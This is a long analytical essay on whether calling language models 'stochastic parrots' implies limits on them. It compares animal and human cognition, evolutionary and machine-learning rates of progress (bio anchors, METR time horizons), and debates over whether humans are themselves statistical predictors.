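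The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in 1987 that other animals don't differ from one another in intelligence and that humans stand apart because they have language, especially syntax. Pepperberg objects that Alex had no formal syntax and yet managed an inference that two number-trained chimpanzees, Ai and Sheba, hadn't shown. A chimpanzee has several times as many forebrain neurons as a grey parrot, so this result is also hard to explain with a simple scaling account. Pepperberg suspects that the training made the difference, because Alex had learned a richer set of symbols, grouped into categories such as colour and shape.

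Other researchers look for the explanation in what people learn from each other. In cumulative culture, each generation keeps most of what earlier ones discovered and adds a little, so people end up with tools and methods that nobody could have invented alone. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people had long lived well. Although the explorers' brains were as large as anyone's, they didn't know how to make a local fern called nardoo safe to eat, and they ate it without the proper preparation.

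A simple calculation shows why small differences in learning might matter so much. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction r of what the last one knew and adds an amount a of its own. Knowledge then levels off at

K = a ÷ (1 − r)

If each generation keeps half of what the last one knew, knowledge settles at twice what one generation can discover. At 90% it settles at ten times that amount, and at 99% at a hundred times. A species that copied slightly better than its relatives could end up knowing far more, even if its individuals reasoned no better.

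Lewis Dean and colleagues tested for such a difference in 2012 with a puzzle box whose three stages each built on the one before. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. At least two children reached it in most of the groups of young children, and the children taught and copied each other far more than the chimpanzees did. Alex also slightly supports the cultural account, since human symbols and teaching let a parrot's brain do things that nobody has seen a wild parrot do.

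These explanations can all be partly true, because a larger memory would help a child copy accurately, and language would help people teach. Overall, the evidence suggests that size mattered but was probably not enough by itself. Even the account of Penn and colleagues doesn't support the argument from parrots, because evolution produced the difference in kind, whatever it is, in a lineage that had once lacked it.

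### What observers can infer from their own existence

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. They reasoned that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, human engineers probably can too. Shulman and Bostrom found a problem that affects any inference from the human case. Even if intelligent life arises on only a few planets, everyone who can ask about it lives on one of them and will find that evolution produced their ancestors, however unlikely that was.

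They compare two possibilities. In one, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Bayes' rule says how far an observation should change the odds between two such hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if intelligence is hard to evolve ÷ chance of the observation if it is easy)

In both cases, an observer who already exists is certain to find that intelligence evolved on her planet, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

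Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right calculation. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and observers arise on 500 of them if intelligence is easy to evolve but on only one if it's hard. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for whichever hypothesis implies more observers, so it favours the easy one by 500 to 1. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all observers who exist. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding this on yours favours neither hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom note that the first approach supports easy evolution almost before anyone looks at the evidence, which some people find objectionable.

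This weakens the human case as evidence about how likely human-level cognition was to evolve. Humans are still a counterexample to the claim that limited animals never have descendants with human-level cognition, since one case is enough to refute it.

Parrots, crows and octopuses are better evidence about the odds, because humans don't descend from them and could have existed without them. In a set of slides, Shulman infers that their level of intelligence was relatively easy to evolve from an ancestor something like a flatworm, and he lists three ways to interpret this. Human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve too. The step from a crow's level to a human's may be the hard one. Or the shared ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend, so that these animals and humans all benefited from the same lucky start. Birds and mammals separately gained large numbers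 of neurons, which fits all three interpretations because it doesn't show how hard it was to go further.

The selection effect also makes the parrots' record less surprising. The first species able to ask why others never reached its level will find that none have, even if several would have done so given another 50 million years.

### A name and its limits

The claim that improving a language model is like working on a parrot is the weakest part of the argument. A limit on one thing applies to another only if both share its cause. Parrots have to carry their brains in flight, feed them every day and raise chicks before predators kill them. Language models don't face these constraints, and their developers can add parameters whenever they expect the benefit to be worth the cost of the electricity.

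Language models may run out of useful text, or they may need the experience of the physical world that LeCun thinks they lack. The evolution of parrots is not evidence for or against either limit.

The label says only that a model, like a parrot, repeats words without understanding them. Real parrots often do this, but it doesn't explain why they haven't reached human-level cognition, since Alex used words to answer new questions and still fell far short of it. Bender and Koller's earlier paper made much the same criticism of language models using a very intelligent octopus, and if that had supplied the popular name, people might now be asking why octopuses never reached human-level cognition. The same reasoning applied to a "stochastic toddler" would predict human-level cognition within about 20 years.

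Calling a language model a parrot gives no reason to think it has a parrot's limits. Human evolution is no better for predicting what a language model could become, because the model isn't an early primate either.

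## Whether evolution's pace can be compared with that of machine learning

The argument from parrots and the argument from human origins both apply a result of evolution to machine learning. A common objection to both is that evolution and machine learning run at such different speeds that results from one can't be carried over directly to the other. One name for this problem is "impedance mismatch", a term from electrical engineering.

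Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in a circuit that carries alternating current. When a cable meets a device with a different impedance, some of the signal bounces back. The share of the power that reflects is

((Z₂ − Z₁) ÷ (Z₂ + Z₁))²

where Z₁ is the cable's impedance and Z₂ the device's. If both are 50 ohms, nothing reflects. If the device has 450 ohms, 64% of the power comes back, although neither part is faulty. An engineer can fix this by putting a matching circuit between the two. The equivalent for evolution and machine learning would be a conversion rate, such as the number of generations that equal one step of training.

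The time-scale objection applies to both optimistic and pessimistic comparisons with evolution. Parrots have gone tens of millions of years without reaching human-level cognition, but engineers may be able to try designs much faster than natural selection does. Human evolution also doesn't show that engineers will succeed soon. About 600 million years passed between the first neurons and modern humans, so an otherwise identical process running a million times faster would still take 600 years.

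### Counting generations

Macaws and grey parrots separated 30 million years ago, which is 3 million generations at ten years each. The human line split from the chimpanzees' 6.5 million years ago, which is 260,000 generations at 25 years each. These inputs are rough, because small parrots breed much younger than large ones and estimates of the split from chimpanzees differ by several million years. But even if a parrot generation is 15 years, a human one is 20, and the human-chimpanzee split was 9 million years ago, there have been 2 million parrot generations and only 450,000 human ones.

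The starting dates are also somewhat arbitrary. Parrots and humans share an ancestor, so their lineages have had the same number of years to evolve since then. Time alone therefore can't explain why only one reached human-level cognition.

Bacteria are a more extreme case. At one generation a day, they go through 3 million generations in about 8,200 years, yet they have existed for more than 3 billion years without evolving a brain.

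Populations that evolve for the same number of generations can gain different abilities, as an experiment with bacteria shows. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor under identical conditions. Zachary Blount and colleagues reported in 2008 that after about 31,500 generations, one population, but none of the other eleven, had started feeding on citrate, which had been in all the flasks from the beginning. When the researchers restarted the successful population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later, apparently because an earlier mutation had made it possible.

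### What counts as one iteration

People often assume that machine learning gets through far more iterations than evolution. That depends on what an iteration is.

| Possible iteration | What changes | Typical length | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot generation | The mix of genes in a population | 10 years | 3 million since macaws and grey parrots separated |
| Generation on the human line | The mix of genes in a population | 25 years | 260,000 since the split from chimpanzees |
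| Gradient step | All the parameters of one model | Seconds | About 94,000 for GPT-3 |
| Training run | A whole model, starting from random parameters | Hours to months | Over 400 in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling study |
| Model release | The design, data and training methods | Months | Three whole-numbered GPT models from 2020 to 2025 |

A gradient step is one adjustment of the parameters during training. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, at about 3.2 million per step, so it took roughly 94,000 steps. This is about a third of the number of generations on the human line and a thirtieth of the number for parrots. GPT-3's training was fast because each step took seconds.

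None of the units in the table matches a biological generation exactly. A gradient step involves no population or offspring. A training run resembles a lifetime of learning more than a generation. A release is perhaps the closest, since developers keep much of what worked in the last model and change the rest, but they make those changes deliberately. Scott Alexander made a similar point when he compared evolution to the company that designs a model. The possible counts range from three to 94,000 iterations, so no single conversion rate looks natural.

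### How much a step can achieve

Biologists have tried to measure how much natural selection achieves in one generation. Motoo Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), defined genetic information by how unlikely it is that the genes would have arisen by chance:

information in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability of arising by chance)

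If selection spreads a useful gene variant from one animal in 1,024 to the whole population, the population gains 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. This spread takes many generations. Kimura estimated an average rate of about 0.29 bits per generation, which would add up to about 75,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, on the human line since the split from chimpanzees.

Robert Worden reached a similar figure in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995). He calculated that a species gains at most a few bits per generation, and that the human brain differs from a chimpanzee's by no more than 5 kilobytes of genetic design. The physicist David MacKay calculated a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his 2003 textbook on information theory, an asexual population gains about one bit per generation, but a sexual one can gain up to roughly the square root of its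 genome size in bits, or about 30,000 bits per generation for a genome of a billion bits.

MacKay's figure comes from a simplified model in which every part of the genome contributes separately to fitness, so it is closer to a best case than a measurement. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik later proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They found that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many places in the genome.

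A gradient step can add much more information. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, GPT-3 could store 630 billion bits. Averaged over 94,000 training steps, that is at most about 6.7 million bits per step, more than 200 times MacKay's figure and over 20 million times Kimura's. The real amount is probably well below this maximum.

The advantage comes from the gradient, which gives a direction for every parameter, whereas selection depends only on how well a whole animal survived and reproduced. In the example with "branch", "roof" and "piano", training raised one score and lowered two. A mutation that moved each score up or down at random would get all three directions right one time in eight. With N parameters, a small random step typically changes the loss by only about 1/√N as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it raises the loss.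 For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, 1/√N is about 1 in 420,000.

Evolution makes up for some of this by testing many variants at once, since each animal is a separate trial. Also, a few kilobytes of genetic change can affect how a brain grows and learns, while millions of bits in a language model may record song lyrics and postcodes. Gaining bits faster therefore doesn't necessarily mean progressing faster towards human-level cognition.

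### Language models as Darwinian creatures

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that training a language model is evolution, only much faster. The two linguists want to show that we can learn nothing from language models about whether children are born with a grammar. They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which "Darwinian" creatures inherit fixed behaviour, "Skinnerian" ones learn by reward during their lives, "Popperian" ones try out actions in imagination, and "Gregorian" ones think with tools such as language.

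Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro place a language model at the Darwinian level. They treat the possible settings of its parameters as the population, human text as the environment, prediction error as the selection pressure, and each gradient step as a small mutation.

The last comparison is the weakest. They define evolution as blind variation and selection across a population over generations, but pretraining adjusts a single model in a direction calculated to reduce its errors. Reinforcement learning is more like selection because the model tries different answers and training reinforces those that score well, but the parameter updates still follow a gradient.

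Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's figures don't support the comparison either. They say a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training material, a number they got from ChatGPT. The number is plausible, because 300 billion tokens are about 225 billion words, which would take some 2,850 years to read at 150 words a minute without sleep. They say this comes close to an evolutionary scale, but it is only about 114 human generations. They also claim, without a source, that models go through more "generations" than have occurred in the whole history of life. If a gradient step counts as a generation, GPT-3 went through fewer generations than *E. coli* can in 40 years at seven a day.

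They are more convincing about limits. A transformer's design restricts what it can learn, much as a genome does. They also compare a model trained only on text to a fish that evolved in water and can't breathe air. Faster training would not remove either restriction.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope made a different argument that evolution is a poor guide, in an essay that won first prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He was replying to Nate Soares, who predicts a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in what AI systems can do. Soares cites the rapid growth of human abilities as a precedent. Pope thinks that growth had a cause that doesn't exist in machine learning.

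On his account, evolution tunes learners rather than doing the learning. An animal's brain changes billions of times during its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the species' genes carries over. Humans preserve much of what they learn by passing it on through culture.

Pope estimates how much difference culture made. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while the genes get one. If just one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, then

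1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The inputs are guesses, and the calculation counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope considers this conservative because he thinks brains learn more efficiently than evolution. The result also depends on the share that survives, and if that were only one part in a billion, culture would be no faster than genes. But people went from the first steam engines to spacecraft in under three centuries with almost the same genes, so culture is clearly much faster, whatever the exact ratio.

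What a language model learns during training remains in its parameters. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the earlier computation wouldn't help them much. If each new model uses ten times as much computation as the last, all its predecessors together used only about 11% as much as the new one. Recovering that learning would therefore not produce a gain comparable to the one humans made when culture began to preserve what had previously been lost.

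Pope's argument also weakens the comparison with parrots. When the parrot Alex died in 2007, nearly everything he had learned in three decades of training was lost. A developer can copy a trained model's parameters and continue training from there. Evolution's slow progress is therefore poor evidence about machine learning, which doesn't have to lose what each model learns.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), objects to the claim that evolution is no evidence that AI will make sudden leaps. If human abilities had instead grown gradually over millions of years, he says, it would be odd if that had made nobody less inclined to expect such leaps. So the sudden acceleration that did happen must be some evidence for them.

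Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope brings back the comparison he had rejected when he allows that progress might speed up sharply once AI systems contribute to AI research or look for their own training data. To Mowshowitz, this closely resembles people learning to teach one another, which is the mechanism Pope uses to explain the human case. Pope expects a smaller jump because neither change would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before. But Mowshowitz points out that many copies of a human-level AI researcher, all working at computer speed, might be such a process.

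In a reply to Mowshowitz, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probability. If the human leap was almost certain to happen whether or not there is some general tendency towards leaps, then observing it tells us nothing about that tendency. The relevant ratio is

chance of a human leap if the tendency exists ÷ chance of a human leap if it doesn't

Pope takes the chance of the leap to be about 1 with or without a general tendency, because culture would have produced it anyway. Someone who is only 80% sure that culture was enough would put the chance without a general tendency at 0.8. If the leap was certain given the tendency, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, which would move even odds on the tendency to 1.25 to 1, or about 56%. The human case is therefore some evidence unless we are certain of Pope's explanation, as Mowshowitz argues, but it is weak evidence if that explanation is probably correct,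 as Pope argues.

Neither of them disputes that humans keep learning throughout their lives. Mowshowitz cites a comment by Steven Byrnes that people and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could learn autonomously in this way, but the language models of the time couldn't. If human-level cognition requires that ability, faster pretraining won't provide it.

### Ten to the forty-first

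Evolution and machine learning can be compared by computation instead of by years or generations. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) does this to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its six estimates, the evolution anchor, is based on the total computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons.

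She assumes that most of our ancestors were more like tiny worms than like mammals. About 10²¹ nematode worms are alive at any time, and each performs perhaps 10⁴ operations a second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

Cotra was sceptical of this anchor and said she had spent less time on it than on the others. She thought training would probably need less computation than it implied, for two reasons. Animal populations are as large as their food supply allows, which may be far larger than a search for intelligence requires. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can still die in a flood. She gave about a 10% chance that training with 2020 methods would need more computation than the anchor allows.

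The example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, supports her doubts. Training it took about 10²³ operations. She estimates that animal nervous systems performed that many in less than a second. If gradient training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

Nuño Sempere objected that the estimate leaves out the animals' environment. Repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating food, weather and terrain as well as neurons, and the computation needed would depend on the level of detail. Adding 40% to the computation would provide 4 × 10²⁴ operations a second for the environment, or about 8 billion for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which might be enough for a fairly detailed landscape. Divided among the worms, however, the same total would provide only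 4,000 operations a second for each. Training on text avoids most of this computation because people have already written the text.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to check the total using energy. They started from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and converted energy into operations at the efficiency of a human brain or body. They got upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's estimate. They describe the work as an unpolished draft, and its summary doesn't fully explain the apparent agreement. At a brain's efficiency, all the sunlight of 600 million years would power about 10⁴⁷ operations, so their totals apparently depend on further assumptions about how little of that energy went into computation.

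The choice of anchor matters far more than these corrections. Cotra also calculated the computation in one human brain over 32 years:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

This is 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. Which anchor applies depends on whether training a model is more like raising a child or repeating the evolution of the species. A child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random parameters in a design shaped by engineers. Neither comparison fits exactly, so Cotra's method uses a range of conversion rates.

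Alexander's 2026 article *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency actually tripled each year. Together with growth in computing power, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected. (The article gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's own figure is 10⁴¹.)

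Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020, effective computation would reach 10⁴¹ in about 32 years at the slower rate and 17 or 18 at the faster one. If the evolution anchor were a thousand times too low, correcting it would add only three years at the faster rate. These figures show that an estimate based on evolution depends heavily on how fast engineers improve their methods, which we can't learn from evolution. They are not forecasts, since the faster path would need billions of times as much raw computation as in 2020, and nobody knows whether chips, power stations and budgets could grow that much.

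### A measured rate of change

Researchers can also measure directly how fast language models are improving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
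| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The 2025 figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew more than fivefold in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were closer to four months.

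In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, so the 2025 and 2026 figures in the table are not strictly comparable. METR also warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear goals, unlike much of what people do at work. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length.

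Even so, the measurements are much better evidence about the pace of machine learning than anything in the fossil record. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would double 30 times in one ten-year parrot generation, growing about a billionfold. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a limit that parrots would take a million years to overcome, if they ever did, is weak evidence about what engineers can change in a year.

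The trend hasn't kept a fixed speed either. Alexander notes a bend around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering. That was a change of method, and running the earlier kind of training faster wouldn't have produced it.

### What a faster clock cannot supply

If natural selection acted a thousand times faster on parrots in the same forests, it would still favour whatever helped them leave more offspring there. Similarly, training a model faster on an unsuitable objective produces the same result sooner. The architecture can also be the obstacle, as it was for Zhao and colleagues' single-layer networks, which never learned to add the longer numbers.

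A faster computer also gets through its training data sooner without creating any more. Where the data come from trying things out, the delay before a result is known can matter more than the speed of the computer. Cotra included this delay in her formula for the neural-network estimates:

training computation = F × H × K × Pᵃ

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, and H is how many seconds of experience each trial takes to produce a measure of the model's performance. K × Pᵃ is the number of trials, which grows with P, the number of parameters. Her median estimate was about 10³¹ operations when H was seconds to minutes, and 10³⁸, ten million times as many, when H was typically around a year.

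Alexander thinks the longest delays are probably unnecessary, because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. This works best where each piece has a quick test. A program can check a proof in Lean or run a piece of code within minutes, so a model can practise on millions of examples. But a trial of whether a heart drug prevents deaths over five years still takes five years, even if a faster computer helps choose a better drug.

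## The reply that humans fit the description too

On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine, Weil (2023) reports that Bender was not amused and said this reply turns up "ridiculously frequently". In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture on the humanities, Bender (2026) still gave a whole slide to the question of how anyone knows that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself.

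Altman gave no argument, and readers can take his sentence in opposite ways. It may mean that people understand less than they suppose. Or it may mean that a stochastic parrot can understand things, because people are stochastic parrots and people do understand things. Taken like that, it is a reductio, an argument that rejects a claim by showing that it leads to an unacceptable conclusion:

1. Anything that learns language from other people's words and produces speech by a partly random process lacks understanding.
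2. Humans learn language from other people's words and produce speech by a partly random process.
3. So humans lack understanding.
4. But humans do understand.
5. So the claim in step 1 is false.

The reply is valid. Step 1 applies to everything, including people, so one person who understands one sentence is enough to refute it.

Careful critics who believe step 1 are harder to find. Bender and her co-authors included the words "without any reference to meaning" in their description, so on their account humans don't fit it. The reductio works better against the short version common in online arguments, that "it's only statistics" settles the matter. *It's Parrots All The Way Down*, a forum thread, quotes a satirical paper on this: if language models are parrots because they learn from statistical patterns in text, what about humans, who learned through statistical exposure to language? The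 paper also defines a stochastic parrot as something that recombines patterns by probability "without true understanding". That definition includes both a process and a lack of understanding, and people who use the label often demonstrate the process and then assume the lack of understanding.

### A "stochastic human"

In another version of the reply, developers keep improving a parrot-like system until it matches a person in everything people do with language. By the logic of the phrase, the system would then be a "stochastic human". But people are already stochastic humans, since chance affects what they say, and nobody counts that against them, so "stochastic" would no longer mark a deficiency.

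The argument is right about the word "stochastic", but the criticism was in "parrot", which the argument has replaced with "human". "Matched a person" is also ambiguous. If it means that the system behaves like a person, a critic can accept the argument and still deny that the system understands. If it means that the system understands as a person does, the argument is circular. Either way, the argument gives no reason to think that anyone could improve the system that far.

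*Memetic Judo #3*, a forum post from 2023, argues that a stochastic parrot could in principle be generally intelligent. It reasons that humans have general intelligence, the brain is a physical system, mathematical functions can approximate the behaviour of any physical system, and a large enough neural network can approximate any function. The last premise is true, at least for continuous functions over a limited range of inputs, but it guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. Training on text may never find them.

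An article by the Vatican Observatory attacks Altman's remark more directly. A language model could in principle run on gears and levers, like the mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, and the author asks whether anyone would then find it plausible that the model is our equivalent. The author argues that we know everything about a switch or a gear but cannot build even one living cell, so we have no rational basis for equating the two.

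That is a fair reply to someone who thinks a mind and a language model are no different, as a friend of the author did. But the reductio only requires them to share the properties in step 1, not to be the same. And you can understand a switch without knowing what billions of switches are computing. Anthropic built Claude but had to run experiments to find out how it determines where to break a line.

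### Chance in what people say

If you ask someone on two different mornings to describe her kitchen, she will use different words. Neurons fire somewhat irregularly, so part of this variation is probably noise.

A critic could answer that chance plays a different role in people than in models. When a person hesitates between "sofa" and "couch", chance affects only how she says something she has already decided to say. A model's random draw can also pick between "Paris" and "Lyon", which changes what the text claims. This difference holds in many cases, but not all. People sometimes find out what they think by talking, and Claude had chosen the rhyme "fight" before it wrote the line that ended with it.

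In the comments on *Memetic Judo #3*, one reader argued that a random process produces truths only incidentally, and that a system more random than we are can't be more powerful. Cryptography offers a counterexample. Software that needs a very large prime number usually tests candidates by a random method. In each round it picks a number at random and does a calculation with it. A prime always passes, and any other number passes at most one time in four. The chance that a number that isn't prime gets through 20 rounds is therefore at most

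(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion

This method uses chance but is far more reliable than a person with a pencil. It doesn't understand prime numbers, but it shows that a random process can be reliable. Another commenter pointed out that a language model can also write without any randomness.

### Infants who count syllables

Everyone agrees that children learn language from other people, but some dispute that they learn it from statistical patterns, as a language model does. Children seem to learn at least one part of language this way.

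Speech has no reliable pauses between words, so an infant has to work out where words begin and end. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested one way of doing this in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996). They invented words such as "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu", and had a synthesiser speak four such words in random order for two minutes, in a flat voice without pauses. The only clue to the boundaries was how reliably one syllable followed another:

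transitional probability of Y after X = frequency of XY ÷ frequency of X

Inside a word, this probability was 1, because "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word it was about 1/3, because any of the other three words could come next. Afterwards, the infants listened longer to unfamiliar strings than to the words, even when the strings contained syllables that had sometimes occurred in that order across a word boundary. Infants often listen longer to something new, so these infants had apparently picked out the words.

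An n-gram model uses much the same information, so this is good evidence that people do some of what critics call parroting. But an infant who has picked out "bidaku" hasn't learned a meaning for it. Infants can find similar patterns in sequences of musical tones, which don't refer to anything.

In 2007, Katharine Graf Estes and colleagues played a similar stream of speech to 17-month-olds and then taught them names for objects. The children learned a name if it had been a word in the stream, but not if it had spanned the boundary between two words. Hearing which syllables occurred together had prepared the children to learn a word's meaning, but they still needed to see the object it named.

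### Whether the brain runs on prediction

Alexander argues more broadly in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people are predictors too, though they predict "sense-data", meaning what they will see, hear and feel next. In his example, the best way to predict what a tiger will do to you is to know about tigers, so a brain that learns by predicting ends up with a model of the world.

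He relies on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. A simple version of the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (signal − prediction)

where K is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the signal is reliable compared with the prediction. Suppose you pick up a milk carton that you expect to weigh 1,000 grams, and the first feel of it suggests 200. With a K of 0.75, your new estimate is 1,000 + 0.75 × (200 − 1,000) = 400 grams. The error corrects the estimate much as a wrong guess about "branch" and "roof" corrected the scores in pretraining.

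There is good evidence that brains use prediction errors in some tasks, but Alexander presents the general theory as more secure than it is. A standard objection is that a creature whose only aim was to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Defenders answer that an animal also expects food and company, so an empty dark room would soon surprise it. That answer works, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can explain almost any behaviour by adding a suitable expectation. In *Is prediction necessary to understand language? Probably not* (2016), Falk Huettig and Nivedita Mani accept that listeners often predict, but argue that many experiments use slow, clear speech that makes prediction unusually easy.

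The best-known comparison of people with language models is *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues. Nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers used numerical representations of each word to predict the electrical activity around the time the patients heard it, and did better than chance even for activity several hundred milliseconds before the word began. Separately, they asked 50 people to guess each next word of the transcript. The words that more people guessed correctly tended to be those to which GPT-2 assigned higher probabilities, with a correlation of 0.79.

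Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, continually predicts the next word. But the early signal could also arise because neighbouring words in ordinary speech are related, so activity caused by one word carries some information about the next, even in a brain that predicts nothing. In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same early effects when they replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech or with fixed word vectors, neither of which can predict anything. Their result makes this kind of recording weaker evidence that brains predict words than it first seemed, though it doesn't rule prediction out.

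Even if listeners predict words, they may not have learned language that way. A chess player predicts her opponent's moves, but she may have learned the game from a book of rules. The commenter who attacked randomness argued more convincingly that nothing shows people form their beliefs by token prediction alone.

Manheim's argument in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* relies less on neuroscience. If a system can't really reason because optimization shaped it, he argues, then humans can't either, since evolution and development shaped us. He adds that LeCun accepts something close to this conclusion and denies that humans are general reasoners. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to ask which kinds of optimization can produce reasoning. Manheim's argument is the better one because it remains sound even if predictive processing turns out to be wrong.

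### Words, eyes and hands

A child hears far fewer words than a language model reads. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, set a limit of 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by the age of 13. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the comparison looks like this:

| Learner | Words | Multiple of the child's total |
|---|---|---|
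| Child by the age of 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Chinchilla | About 1 trillion | About 10,500 |
| A model trained on 10 trillion tokens | 7.5 trillion | 75,000 |

Children and language models clearly learn differently. A good answer from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a child, because the model's training data is much more likely to have included something similar. But needing more examples doesn't show that a model fails to understand, since a slower learner may end up knowing just as much.

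For grammar, the gap may matter less than it seems. In 2023, the best entries in the first BabyLM contest outscored some models trained on trillions of words. The contest tested grammar and standard language tasks, so the results aren't evidence that a small model would know as much about the world as a 13-year-old.

Counting everything the senses supply reverses the comparison. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

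16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each come to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has taken in about 50 times as much. This figure needs some caution because most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as it was a moment earlier, and children born blind learn to talk without any of it.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a fairly simple network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, together with the words people said around him. The child wore the camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned which words went with which images. When it had to match a word to one of four pictures, it chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Associations can therefore teach some of the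 link between words and things if the learner receives both, but a model trained only on text receives only the words.

A child can also experiment, by dropping a spoon to see what happens or saying "ball" to find out whether anyone passes it. A model in pretraining processes fixed text and can't experiment this way. Models that use tools have some of this ability, though usually with much less variety than a toddler has.

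Children sometimes go beyond the language they receive. From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no shared sign language. The children created one that no adult had taught them, and younger pupils gave it more grammatical structure than the first group had used. This refutes the theory that people only recombine the language they receive, but it doesn't refute the reductio, which requires only one person who learned from others.

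### What people mean by a borrowed phrase

Bender and Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, argued about how children learn on a conference panel in July 2022. Weil reports that Manning called children's learning "self-supervised", like a language model's, while Bender said that children learn in relationships with their caregivers. The studies of children and foreign television support Bender's view for young children. Manning thinks that facial expressions and gestures add only "marginal" information to the words. That is hard to believe of a one-year-old, who is still working out what the words are.

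Bender answered Altman's comparison in a WHYY radio interview, *Artificial voices sound like us*. She granted that people pick up and reuse each other's ideas and phrases, but said they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they want to get something across. For example, someone who tells a grieving friend "I'm sorry for your loss" is using a stock phrase to express sympathy she feels.

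This is the best objection to the comparison because it holds even if people borrow their language, and it identifies what the comparison leaves out. It doesn't show that every model lacks communicative intent, which needs a separate argument. It also describes people at their best, since they sometimes recite prayers in languages they don't know and repeat slogans they couldn't explain. But calling a language model a parrot means saying that it never does anything else, which is plainly false of people.

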